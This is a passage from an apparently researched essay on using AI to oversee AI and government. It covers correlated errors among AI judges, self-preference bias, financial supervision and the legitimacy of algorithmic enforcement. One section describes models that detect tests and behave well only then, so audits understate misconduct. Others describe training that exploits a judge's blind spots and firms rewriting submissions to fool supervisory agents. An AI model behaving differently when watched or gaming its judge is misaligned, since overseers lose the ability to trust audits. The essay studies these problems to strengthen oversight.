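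The AI researchers reached 85% by repeatedly testing and revising their methods, and their results were compared with those from ideas by experienced human researchers. If the human ideas went through fewer rounds of revision, part of the difference reflects the number of attempts. Anthropic's summary says the fixes did not degrade the models' other abilities, but the paper says only that the fixes "largely" preserved those abilities.

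Chen and colleagues conclude that automating this work "may be practical in the near term", but only for well-characterised failures that public benchmarks can already measure. This limit matters because the agents need a score to optimise, and the misalignment that Anthropic's audits missed before release had no such score at the time. Automated repair therefore makes it more urgent to find unknown failures, which is the part of the job that auditor models do least reliably.

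### Regulators with agents of their own

Regulators can use similar methods to check whether companies follow the rules. Suppose a lender must tell customers about a new fee at least 14 days before charging it. Ordinary code can compare the notice date with the charge date for every customer. If the rule also says that the notice must be easy to understand, a language model can assess every notice. It is then acting as a judge model, so the regulator needs to know how often its judgments match people's.

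The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, relies heavily on the second kind of rule. Its Consumer Duty sets the outcomes firms should achieve for customers instead of listing every step. Automated compliance checks at the FCA would therefore often involve judgement, and a model's quick answer would not settle whether a firm had broken the rule.

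In July 2026 the FCA published *The Mills Review*, a review of AI in retail finance that its board had commissioned from Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) recommends that the FCA build an "Agentic Supervisory Model", in which AI helps human supervisors spot patterns across many firms. His main argument is that some dangers don't show up inside any single firm. For example, if hundreds of lenders rely on the same few AI models, one faulty update could lead them all to make the same mistake in the same week, and each lender would see only its own part of the problem.

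The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the FCA could use AI in authorising, supervising and taking enforcement action against firms, with AI agents sorting the documents that firms submit. The Mills Review sets out five roles for people as AI becomes more autonomous: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A consultant makes the decision after AI recommends one, an approver authorises an action that AI has prepared, and an observer only monitors what the AI does. The Review would let the FCA's own systems reach the approver level but not the observer level.

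Even the approver level may be too ambitious for decisions that seriously affect a firm. According to Aveni, which sells AI to financial firms, the Review finds that meaningful human control becomes difficult to prove at this stage. The FCA would then be asking firms for evidence of control that it might struggle to produce itself. Reed and colleagues add that a language model's explanation of its reasoning need not have any connection with how it reached the answer. A supervisor who approves an investigation because the agent's reasons sound convincing has not really checked it.

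As with tax audits, the FCA would need to read a random sample of the submissions its agents mark as low priority to find out what the agents miss. Firms could also use agents to rewrite their submissions until a model similar to the FCA's flags no problems, without changing how they treat customers. Before relying on the system, the FCA could test for both problems by hiding known breaches in sample submissions, rewriting some of the submissions to sound reassuring, and counting how many breaches its agents find.

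The FCA's board and executives will decide whether to adopt Mills's recommendations. If they do, Anthropic's experience with averages suggests that supervisors should be able to open the individual files behind any summary, because a serious breach at one firm may barely change a figure for the whole market.

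## Errors shared by the AI that checks and the AI that is checked

A second auditor is useful only for the breaches that the first one misses. If both trained on the same faulty manual, the second will tend to approve the same bad accounts. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that two checkers tend to make on the same cases. Language models learn from much of the same text, so an auditor model or judge model may overlook the mistakes that the target model makes.

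### How much a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss a share q of all breaches, and r is the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, a miss by one checker makes a miss by the other no more likely. If r is 1, they miss exactly the same cases. The share of breaches that both miss is

both miss = q² + r × q × (1 − q)

The first part is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If each checker misses 10%, both miss 1% when r is 0 (0.1 × 0.1) and 5.5% when r is 0.5 (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9). Out of 1,000 breaches, the first checker misses 100, and the second helps as follows:

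| Correlation (r) | Breaches both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

An agency that multiplies the two checkers' miss rates and promises to miss only 1% of breaches could miss more than 5%, even if each checker's stated miss rate is correct.

The formula also applies to false flags if the agency acts only when both checkers flag a case. Suppose each checker flags 5% of sound cases. Both would flag the same sound case 0.25% of the time if their errors were independent, but 2.6% of the time if r were 0.5. The visual check before Alvi Choudhury's arrest had this problem.

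Asking the same model again is the easiest second check, but it adds little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Averaging N answers whose errors have correlation r is equivalent to averaging N / (1 + (N − 1) × r) independent answers, so 30 answers from one model were equivalent to about 1.1. Between different models the correlation was 0.591, and by the same formula, answers from any number of models would be equivalent to at most 1.7 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) also found strong correlations between a model's repeated judgments of the same item in all seven models it tested.

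### What researchers have measured

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. It covers 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 71 models answering 14,042 questions on another, Helm. For each pair of models, it measures how often both gave the same wrong answer to the questions that both got wrong. On Helm this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the three wrong options at random. On the other leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

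Some of this agreement may arise only because a wrong option is so tempting that even unrelated models would choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that raw agreement depends on how likely models in general are to choose the wrong options. Other cases are harder to explain. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

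The 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The formula uses the rate at which both are wrong together, so the 60% can't go straight into it. This joint error rate also matters more for oversight, because a checker that can only pass or fail a case has just one way to be wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that is closer to r. It builds on an older one:

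similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. When both models have the same accuracy, this equals r in the formula above, so these two would both be wrong on 5.5% of questions. Goel and colleagues' version, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

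They then had nine judge models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of those from a large Llama model made by Meta. The Llama model did better on multiple-choice questions, scoring 51% against the small Qwen model's 41%.

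This happens partly because an AI judge tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the marking key, weaker models scored higher than their true accuracy, especially those from the same company as the judge. Stronger models scored lower than their true accuracy because some of their correct answers were marked against the judge's mistakes.

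AI models also make similar errors when they forecast. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is loose. Some overlap is also unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecast is wrong in the same direction.

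Correlated errors also matter to people who seek a second opinion. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview. If the employers had chosen at random, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuitable, but an applicant whom one employer's model wrongly rejects can't count on the other 19 employers to avoid the same mistake.

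### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Both 2025 studies found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of accurate models shared more wrong answers, even after controlling for company and, where known, architecture. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its band. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports the same trend among models that act as agents in financial markets.

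The main challenge comes from *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026). Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. If every model gets easy questions right and hard ones wrong, the models will seem to share errors even if they have nothing else in common. When the researchers adjusted for each question's difficulty, the correlations between the models' errors shrank a great deal, and some became slightly negative.

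Jo and colleagues also showed that this correction can hide real similarity. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations almost disappeared, then returned as they added other companies' models. If all the models in a uniform group get a question wrong, the question looks hard, even if the models share a blind spot. They conclude that the models on the larger, more varied leaderboard have similarities that question difficulty doesn't explain, but that the Helm data are inconclusive.

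Multiple-choice tests can themselves produce misleading patterns. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked at which questions 24 models got right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model.

For someone who relies on AI checkers, the dispute over difficulty matters less than it first seems. If two checkers miss the same fraud because it is hard to spot, the fraud still gets through. But the cause affects the remedy, because another company's model won't help much with a case that is hard for all models.

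Two better checkers can jointly miss fewer breaches even when their errors are more similar. Suppose two older models each miss 20% of breaches, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, and two newer models each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.7. Both older models miss the same breach 8.8% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the newer pair. But the second older model catches 56% of what the first one misses, while the second newer model catches only 29%. The case for paying for a second similar model therefore gets weaker as models improve.

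### Judges that favour their own answers

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to favour its own output over text from other models or people. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) uses the term without claiming that a model has any notion of itself.

A judge may favour its own answer because it is better. To separate this from bias, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used problems with known solutions. On maths problems where only one of two answers was correct, the largest Qwen model was right about 97% of the times it chose its own. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Stronger models made fewer such mistakes overall because they gave fewer wrong answers, but when they did give one, they were more likely to choose it. Having the judge write out long reasoning before its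 verdict reduced the problem.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of the apparent self-preference by AI judges isn't self-preference. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and checked whether the judge's vote changed. Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. One small Llama model voted for its own inferior answers 39% of the time, but this was only 7 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' inferior answers.

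Some bias does seem to remain. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked language models to judge whether computer code would pass particular tests, which can be verified by running the code. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from an unrelated model. It was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so the factor of 20 probably multiplies a small error rate. On simple writing instructions, such as avoiding commas, the bias was much smaller and statistically significant for only two of the 12 judges.

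An AI judge can also be biased against its own output. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compares answers of equal quality and allows for bias in either direction. Its remedy, which has the judge assess several aspects of an answer separately, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

Roytburg and colleagues' objection is good evidence against the claim that AI judges favor their own answers. It should not reassure an auditor much, because a judge that accepts wrong answers from every model is still unreliable.

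Developers' assessments of themselves raise the same concern on a larger scale. Anthropic, for example, has used its own models to rate how far it has automated its AI research. The ratings may be accurate, but Claude is then rating work it helped do, and the company publishing the result has an interest in it. The direction of any error isn't obvious. A model might overrate work that resembles what it would have done, or miss human contributions that nobody recorded.

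Anthropic could test this by giving a random sample of the same work records to outside researchers and another company's model, without saying who did which part. If their ratings matched Claude's, readers would have much more reason to trust the figure.

### Training a system to satisfy its judge

Developers use judge models in training as well as in audits. The judge scores a system's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

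Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are bad, and an AI judge catches 90 of the bad ones. If training removes every kind of bad answer that the judge catches, 10 bad answers remain. The system has improved, but the judge catches none of the remaining 10, so its old detection rate of 90% no longer applies. A second judge with similar blind spots would catch few of them.

Training can also add new faults. If an AI judge scores a confident tone more highly, training on its scores may make a system sound more confident without making it more accurate. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that developers may optimise systems for a judge's biases instead of for what people need. Pombal and colleagues see a risk of a feedback loop when models improve themselves using their own judgments, much as a police forecasting system can learn from records of the patrols it directed.

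It is less clear how large the effect is in practice. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK's AI Security Institute, used interviews with 25 experts to identify more than 20 ways in which oversight of AI could get worse. The report says that the reasoning models write out before answering is the most informative thing to monitor at present, but that it is under significant pressure. Taylor also says that some of the research he would most like to see is on which kinds of training make models harder to monitor, which suggests that nobody knows yet.

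### Systems that behave differently in a test

A model that behaves better when it detects a test can mislead several auditors at once. If a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary conversations, but detects 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, an audit will find misconduct in only 0.4% of its conversations. Running ten times as many tests would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 2%. Adding a second auditor wouldn't help if its tests were just as easy to detect. The two auditors' misses would be highly correlated, even if different companies had built them by different methods, because the misses result from the audited model's behavior.

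Taylor and colleagues say that this already threatens to undermine some audits, and that the same ability could let a model behave differently during training. The experts they interviewed disagreed about whether results from staged opportunities to misbehave are meaningful.

In Taylor's personal view, people can usually catch today's models deliberately doing something bad. He calls current oversight "Not great, not terrible" and expects it to become harder as models become more capable.

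### Who audits the auditor?

If one AI system needs another to check it, the checker seems to need a checker too, and so on without end. Shark calls this the "infinite regress problem" and answers that people must make the final judgment, with independent auditors to keep developers honest. This answer is incomplete because people also make mistakes and can read only a fraction of what the systems produce.

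A better reply is that the chain can end in something that people can check without AI. There are at least three such endpoints, and each has a gap:

| Endpoint | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A proof | A simple program confirms each step of a proof that payment software can never pay an invoice twice | Whether the invoice is genuine |
| A planted case | An auditor hides 50 false invoices among real ones and counts how many the AI finds | Whether real fraud looks like the planted kind |
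| A physical outcome | Someone goes to the warehouse and counts the goods | Harm that is slow to appear or leaves no trace |

None of the three requires trust in another language model. An AI system may write the proof, as long as a program that people understand can check it. The endpoints don't have to cover every case, because a random sample is enough to estimate the AI checker's error rate.

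The regress therefore stops, but often at a narrower question than the one the overseer wanted to answer. Ordinary code can check whether a quoted sentence appears in a contract, but it usually can't determine whether a model deceived a user, so auditors have to rely on people's judgment or on planted deceptions. The objection is strongest for broad questions about a model's character and weakest for payments, code and other work that produces results that can be counted or run.

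### What makes a second check more independent

Buying the second checker from a different company, the simplest remedy, seems to help less than one would hope. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, two models from the same company shared 7 percentage points more of their wrong answers on the larger leaderboard and 2 points more on Helm. These differences are small compared with the average rates of 42% and 60%. The estimation study found no clear difference between models of the same family and other pairs.

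Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested whether a larger auditor model, or one from another family, improves fact-checking on 300 real-world claims. Two model roles proposed quotations for and against each claim, code checked that the quotations were in the evidence, and the auditor assessed them without being told which side had proposed each one. Neither change of auditor made the verdicts more accurate or more independent of a single judge's errors. The procedure gave no verdict on almost half of the claims, so the comparison covers few verdicts and could have missed a modest benefit.

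The extra roles helped: letting the procedure overrule a small judge raised its correct verdicts from 186 to 195. But asking that judge five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict produced 196 at a similar cost. Anyone who sells a panel of AI auditors should have to show that it beats a majority vote from one auditor asked repeatedly.

In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Including accurate judges mattered more than including models from different families.

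Two AI models can share errors even when they use different methods, which should in principle give them different weaknesses. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary judge models, which write an explanation, with "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted answer. The judges repeated 96% of the most confident errors of one decision model, Jev, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Sending a decision model's uncertain cases to a judge saved money, but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

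This evidence against mixing methods is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because the second decision model is an adapted version of a Qwen language model and differs from the judges more in what it returns than in how it works. Rao and Callison-Burch also measured errors against human ratings. On most of the graded tasks, Jev and the judges all gave lower marks than the human raters did, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that weren't in the criteria. If so, clearer criteria would help more than adding another judge.

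Checks that use different evidence look more promising. For example, a model can read an invoice, code can compare its date with the contract, and a person can phone the supplier. A misleading sentence in the invoice would fool only the model. For AI systems, Taylor and colleagues recommend combining checks on what a model writes, what it does and what happens inside it. They add that methods for looking inside models are not yet mature enough to make up for failures elsewhere.

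Human spot checks can be valuable even when people are less accurate than the software. If the two checkers have different miss rates, p and q, the formula becomes

both miss = p × q + r × √(p × (1 − p) × q × (1 − q))

Suppose an AI checker misses 10% of breaches. Adding a second AI that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, would leave 5.5% of breaches undetected. Adding a person who misses 20%, but with a correlation of only 0.1, would leave 3.2%. The person is the better second checker despite missing twice as many breaches alone. These rates are invented, but Rao and Callison-Burch found that on graded tasks the AI judges agreed with each other more than with people, so people probably do add something different.

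Automation bias would raise the correlation and remove this advantage, so the person should judge the case before seeing the AI's verdict. Spot checks also cover few cases. If people read 300 random cases that the AI passed and find no breach, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed cases contain one, assuming they would have noticed any breach. That may be enough for a benefits office, but not for a model that could do serious damage once in 10,000 conversations.

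The remedy for training a model against an AI judge is to keep another judge out of training. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests reserving a whole family of models for evaluation, but concedes that the bias may persist because different models learn from overlapping text. Taylor and colleagues set a stricter condition, that the reserved check should be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the checks used in training. Reserving a check has a drawback, since the most informative check would also be the most useful for training. The developer must also avoid using the reserved judge too often. If it tries 50 versions of a model and releases the one that judge scores highest, it is selecting for the judge's blind spots even though the judge wasn't used in training.

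## Arguments for and against delegating oversight to AI

People arguing about delegating oversight to AI are often answering different questions. Some object that the software makes too many mistakes. Others say a government would have no right to rule people this way even if the software made none. Fewer mistakes would resolve the first objection but could make the second more urgent, because agencies would then use the software more.

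### What supporters expect to gain

Supporters first point out that software can check every return or payment, while the IRS audits about one return in 200. Software also applies the same test each time. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan cites research showing that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that a single judge's decisions vary from day to day. Coglianese and Lai add in *Assessing Automated Administration* that errors in human and group judgement have sometimes led to major tragedies. An automated system should therefore be compared with real officials, who may be tired and inconsistent. But consistency helps only if the test is sound, and Robodebt applied the same false assumption to everyone whose pay it averaged.

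Some also hope that software will resist bribes. If each of 20 officials has a 1% chance of taking a bribe in a given year, there is an 18% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.99²⁰). Optimists imagine AI monitors that keep such an office 99.99% honest, which human supervisors could hardly achieve. But bribed staff can still control what a model reads, which was a weakness of Albania's plan for an AI minister. A corrupted model also affects every file, not just those a single official handles.

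Supporters also argue that software errors are easier to fix than human ones. Retraining 500 caseworkers takes months and may not work, while correcting one line of code changes every later decision. This advantage is real, but it depends on someone finding the error and being willing to correct it. In Australia, tribunal members found the flaw in Robodebt's averaging, but the department kept using it.

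### The bail study

The best-known evidence for delegation concerns bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used records of New York City judges' decisions on whether to release defendants before trial. They trained a model on released defendants to predict who would miss a court date. They then ranked all defendants by predicted risk and simulated jailing those at the top of the list.

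The model's choices reduced missed court dates, which the study calls crime in its main New York analysis, by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants as the judges did. Alternatively, the city could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. If judges jailed 250 of every 1,000 defendants and 100 of the others missed court, gains of this size would reduce missed dates to about 75 with the same number in jail, or reduce the number in jail to about 145 with the same number of missed dates.

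Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem. The simulation assumes they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. That assumption could be wrong if judges saw something the records left out, such as a defendant making threats in the courtroom.

The researchers found a partial way round this. Cases reach New York judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 800 of another 1,000. The model can pick the 100 it rates riskiest of the lenient judge's 900, and the researchers can treat them as jailed. They know how the remaining 800 behaved, so they can compare them with the strict judge's 800. Both groups are the same size, so a difference in behaviour reflects which defendants were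 jailed rather than how many. The method can't test the release of people whom even lenient judges jail, so the simulated fall in the jail population depends more on the assumption about similar records.

The study also considered whether judges were pursuing other aims, such as preventing violent crime or limiting racial disparities, and found that the model could do better than they did on these too. The study is therefore strong evidence that judges rank defendants poorly by risk.

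The simulation is much weaker evidence about what would happen if a court adopted the model. It assumes that the model's ranking decides every case, whereas judges in Kentucky largely ignored their risk tool's recommendations. Albright, interviewed by the Minneapolis Fed, said that algorithms can affect decisions through recommendations as well as predictions. A recommendation to release might sway a judge who learned nothing new from the score, and no simulation based on old decisions would capture that effect.

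### Whether a model is like a thermometer

Even an accurate model needs legal authority. The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which can pass some of it to agencies only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. But courts have accepted principles as vague as the "public interest".

*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) argues that machine learning passes this test easily. A model needs an objective function, a precise statement of what it should maximise or minimise, and this is clearer than most of the goals Congress writes. Courts are far more hostile to handing power to private companies, because companies have their own interests. Coglianese and Lehr reply that an algorithm has no such interests and optimises for whatever objective officials give it. Officials can also reject its output or switch it off. The paper therefore compares the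 algorithm to a thermometer that food regulators use to decide how cold to keep fish.

The comparison works for narrow tasks, such as measuring a radio station's audience, which a court has allowed a private firm to do for a regulator. It works less well for a risk score, because everyone agrees on what a thermometer measures and a second thermometer can check its reading. Choosing what a risk score measures is a policy decision, as the IRS's choice of target showed.

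The claim about self-interest is also dated, because it describes models whose makers specify the goal exactly. Developers of language models can't do this, so they audit their models for behaviour that nobody intended. A vendor that sells a model to an agency also has its own interests.

Coglianese and Lehr concede that officials may be unable to monitor a fast system in real time and could correct it only afterwards. Later correction may be soon enough for a rule about storing fish, but it came too late for many of the people who got Robodebt letters.

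Coglianese and Lehr don't claim that whatever is legal is wise. In a summary of their article, they say that agencies should keep ways for officials to engage with people empathically. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) goes beyond the claim of legality and suggests that responsible automation might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than current practice does.

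### Agencies that give up their expertise

Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Congress hands power to agencies because the world is complicated and agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly. An agency that buys a system it doesn't understand, and then follows the system's output, gives up both its expertise and its flexibility, and Calo and Citron ask why it should keep the power Congress gave it.

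Their main example is Arkansas, which in 2016 stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed and had a software company build an algorithm instead. The system cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Nearly half of the recipients were worse off, and some severely disabled people were left for hours without food or access to a toilet. In court, officials admitted that they didn't know how the system worked and had missed the errors that the recipients' lawyers found. A federal court stopped the state from using it.

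The Arkansas system was both wrong and poorly understood, so we can't tell from it which fault made it illegitimate. Officials might have been unable to explain even a system that allocated care better than the nurses did. If they had measured its errors carefully and could tell when to overrule it, they would still have had a useful kind of expertise, much as a doctor can prescribe a drug without knowing exactly how it works. If they had only trusted the vendor, Calo and Citron's objection would still apply. Their argument is therefore strongest against agencies that buy systems they can't test.

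Calo and Citron would let agencies use the technology, but think they should choose tools that add to their expertise. They say agencies turned to automation largely because of political and financial pressure. An agency that automates to save money on experts is unlikely to keep enough of them to test the software.

### Accurate but illegitimate

The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, asks whether rule by algorithm would be a problem even if it worked. He defines *algocracy* as a system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and so limit how people can take part in those decisions. Even a tax office whose officials choose among cases that software has picked fits this definition.

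Danaher separates two worries that people often treat as one. The first is that governments collect data secretly, without consent. The second is opacity, which means that people can't follow how a system reaches its results. He thinks opacity receives too little attention. A tax office could have everyone's consent to use their bank records and still run a model that nobody understands.

He adapts an argument from the philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts:

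1. We should judge public decisions at least partly by their results.
2. Some people know better than others how to get good results.
3. Decisions are therefore more likely to be legitimate if those people make them.

Estlund presents the argument for rule by experts as a threat, since it seems to justify taking power away from ordinary voters. Danaher applies the same argument to algorithms. The better they perform, the stronger the case for following them, and the less room people have to understand or influence decisions about their own lives.

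Danaher's argument is persuasive because he cares about results as well as procedure. He thinks that rejecting useful algorithms would be morally undesirable because their benefits would be lost. But he also thinks it is hard to adopt them without losing human control and understanding, and he ends up somewhat pessimistic.

How much opacity matters depends on what people need to understand. Coglianese and Lehr (2018), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, say an agency can give an adequate explanation by describing an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. That may be enough for a legislature deciding whether to allow a system, but it doesn't tell a person why the system picked her file.

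*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies more directly to Danaher, arguing that opacity alone doesn't make government illegitimate. Opacity does so when it leads rulers to violate duties they owe to the public, and algorithms don't seem to owe such duties in the relevant sense. This may be true of the software, but it doesn't excuse the officials who use it. A minister still owes people reasons and is responsible for choosing a system that can't provide them.

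Stone and Mittelstadt, in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, criticise much of the debate for equating legitimacy with accuracy, fairness, efficiency or public acceptance. They look instead to consent, public reason and democratic authorisation. For example, a private company would have no right to fine drivers even if its speed cameras were perfect, while a parliament can authorise police to use cameras that sometimes make mistakes, provided drivers can contest the fines.

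Of the ideas about legitimacy here, democratic authorisation gives agencies the clearest guidance on what they would have to do. But it requires lawmakers to know what they are approving. The Australian Cabinet did not know this when it approved Robodebt, so its approval did little to legitimise the scheme.

### When enforcement becomes cheap

Many laws are tolerable partly because governments can't afford to enforce them fully. If an official has to open each file, a government that wants to pursue half a million people needs a large staff. Some of those officials will object, leak documents or work slowly, which limits what a few people at the top can do.

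Software weakens this limit because it lets a project go ahead without a large staff who agree with it. Robodebt sent as many letters in a week as officials had previously examined cases in a year, and one engineer took about a day to write the program for sorting Veterans Affairs contracts.

Coglianese and Lehr consider it an advantage that an algorithm pursues whatever objective officials give it. This is also a danger, because officials could have a model look for tax fraud this year and for the government's critics the next, without needing any caseworker to go along. Greater accuracy increases the danger, since courts would have fewer mistakes to object to and fewer people would escape.

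Cheap enforcement can also reach powerful people. The same methods could check every payment a ministry makes, or find the wealthy taxpayers whose accounts are too complicated for most auditors. Full enforcement might also lead a legislature to repeal a bad law that it had ignored while the law hurt only a few people. But the people who control the system decide whom it investigates, and they have little reason to include themselves.

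Accuracy tests can't deal with this problem, but legal limits on purpose would help. For example, a rule could require an agency to get new authority from the legislature before it uses a system on a new kind of case or greatly increases the number of people it pursues. Courts and inspectors would also need enough staff and software to keep up with the agency. If enforcement becomes 50 times cheaper but appeals don't, the agency gains power over people even if no law changes.

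### Caputo's middle position

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, proposes borrowing rules from administrative law as a middle course between refusing to delegate and delegating everything. Legislatures have long relied on agencies that know more than they do and may not share their aims. He thinks people face a similar problem when they ask AI systems to help govern AI.

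He starts with limited delegation. An AI system should receive a specific task and a clear principle to follow, much as an agency must receive them from Congress. People should decide some matters themselves, such as military uses of autonomous AI, or at least give the AI detailed instructions on them. The system should have to give its real reasons and follow a set procedure, so that people can check its work even when they can't judge the answer. Those affected should be able to comment, and the system should have to respond. For important decisions, an accountable person may still have to accept or reject the result.

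One of his examples is the threshold at which an AI company has to test a model comprehensively for dangerous abilities. Suppose the company first gives every model a cheap screening test for knowledge useful in making biological weapons, and needs a cut-off score for the full evaluation. The details below are invented:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| A clear principle | Managers ask for a cut-off that catches at least 99% of dangerous models and otherwise sends as few as possible for full testing |
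| Reserved matters | People decide what counts as dangerous and whether missing 1% is acceptable |
| Reasons | The AI proposes a score of 40 and sets out its data and the alternatives it rejected |
| Participation | Outside biologists object that the screening test leaves out laboratory skills, and the AI has to answer |
| Sign-off | A named executive accepts or rejects the cut-off |

Caputo lists "critical risk thresholds" among the matters people might refuse to delegate, yet treats setting the threshold for a comprehensive evaluation as a reasonable task for AI. These positions are compatible if people decide how much danger is acceptable and AI works out when to test for it. In practice the two decisions are hard to separate, because an evaluation threshold that is too high lets a dangerous model through untested without anyone deciding to accept the risk.

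The example also shows that a principle can be clear even when there is too little evidence to show that a cut-off meets it. To be 95% confident that a cut-off misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, the company would need to test it on about 300 dangerous models without a single miss, and it may have only three. The AI could still propose a score of 40 and defend it well, so an executive who signs the proposal should ask how many dangerous models it is based on before reading the reasons.

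### Where AI systems differ from agencies

Caputo acknowledges that administrative law often doesn't fit the problems of AI governance. One example is how courts check explanations for decisions. A court can compare an agency's explanation with its emails and question its staff under oath, but it has no such way to check a language model's explanation, which may have no connection with how the model reached its answer. Caputo hopes that techniques for reading a model's internal workings will eventually reveal more than anyone can learn about an official's motives.

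A legislature can also punish an agency by cutting its budget, and an official who lies can lose their job. Nothing comparable deters a model, so penalties have to fall on the company or official who uses it. A thousand copies of one model are likely to share the same errors, whereas the many people an agency employs may disagree with one another.

A more serious difference is who controls the system. Agencies are public bodies, but an AI company might ask its own model to propose the threshold for testing its next model. The courts' objection to private delegation then applies, because the company would gain from a lenient threshold. Public comment and a company executive's signature wouldn't remove that interest. An outside body would have to make the decision, or at least be able to reject it.

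AI is easier to oversee than an agency in one respect, because investigators can rerun a case through it with one fact changed. Administrative law relies on procedure partly because judges can't run such experiments on agencies. Rules that adapt administrative law to AI should require these experiments as well as reasons for decisions.

The law that Caputo borrows from is also changing. Courts used to accept agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, but the Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in 2024. Coglianese and Lehr relied on it when they predicted that courts would rarely object to an agency's choice to use machine learning, so their prediction is now less secure.

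### Asking people to explain what AI built

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that AI developers are drifting towards approving work they don't understand, which would make their approval mean little. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of code will overwhelm people long before any single piece becomes too difficult for an expert to understand.

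Researchers studied code review in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 64% fewer comments per line on code with detectable AI use than reviewers had written in early 2024, and 54% fewer on other code. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, but it doesn't prove that they understand less. Long changes may need fewer comments per line, and some of the "other" code may have involved AI that the researchers couldn't detect. Open projects may also differ from the organisations' private work.

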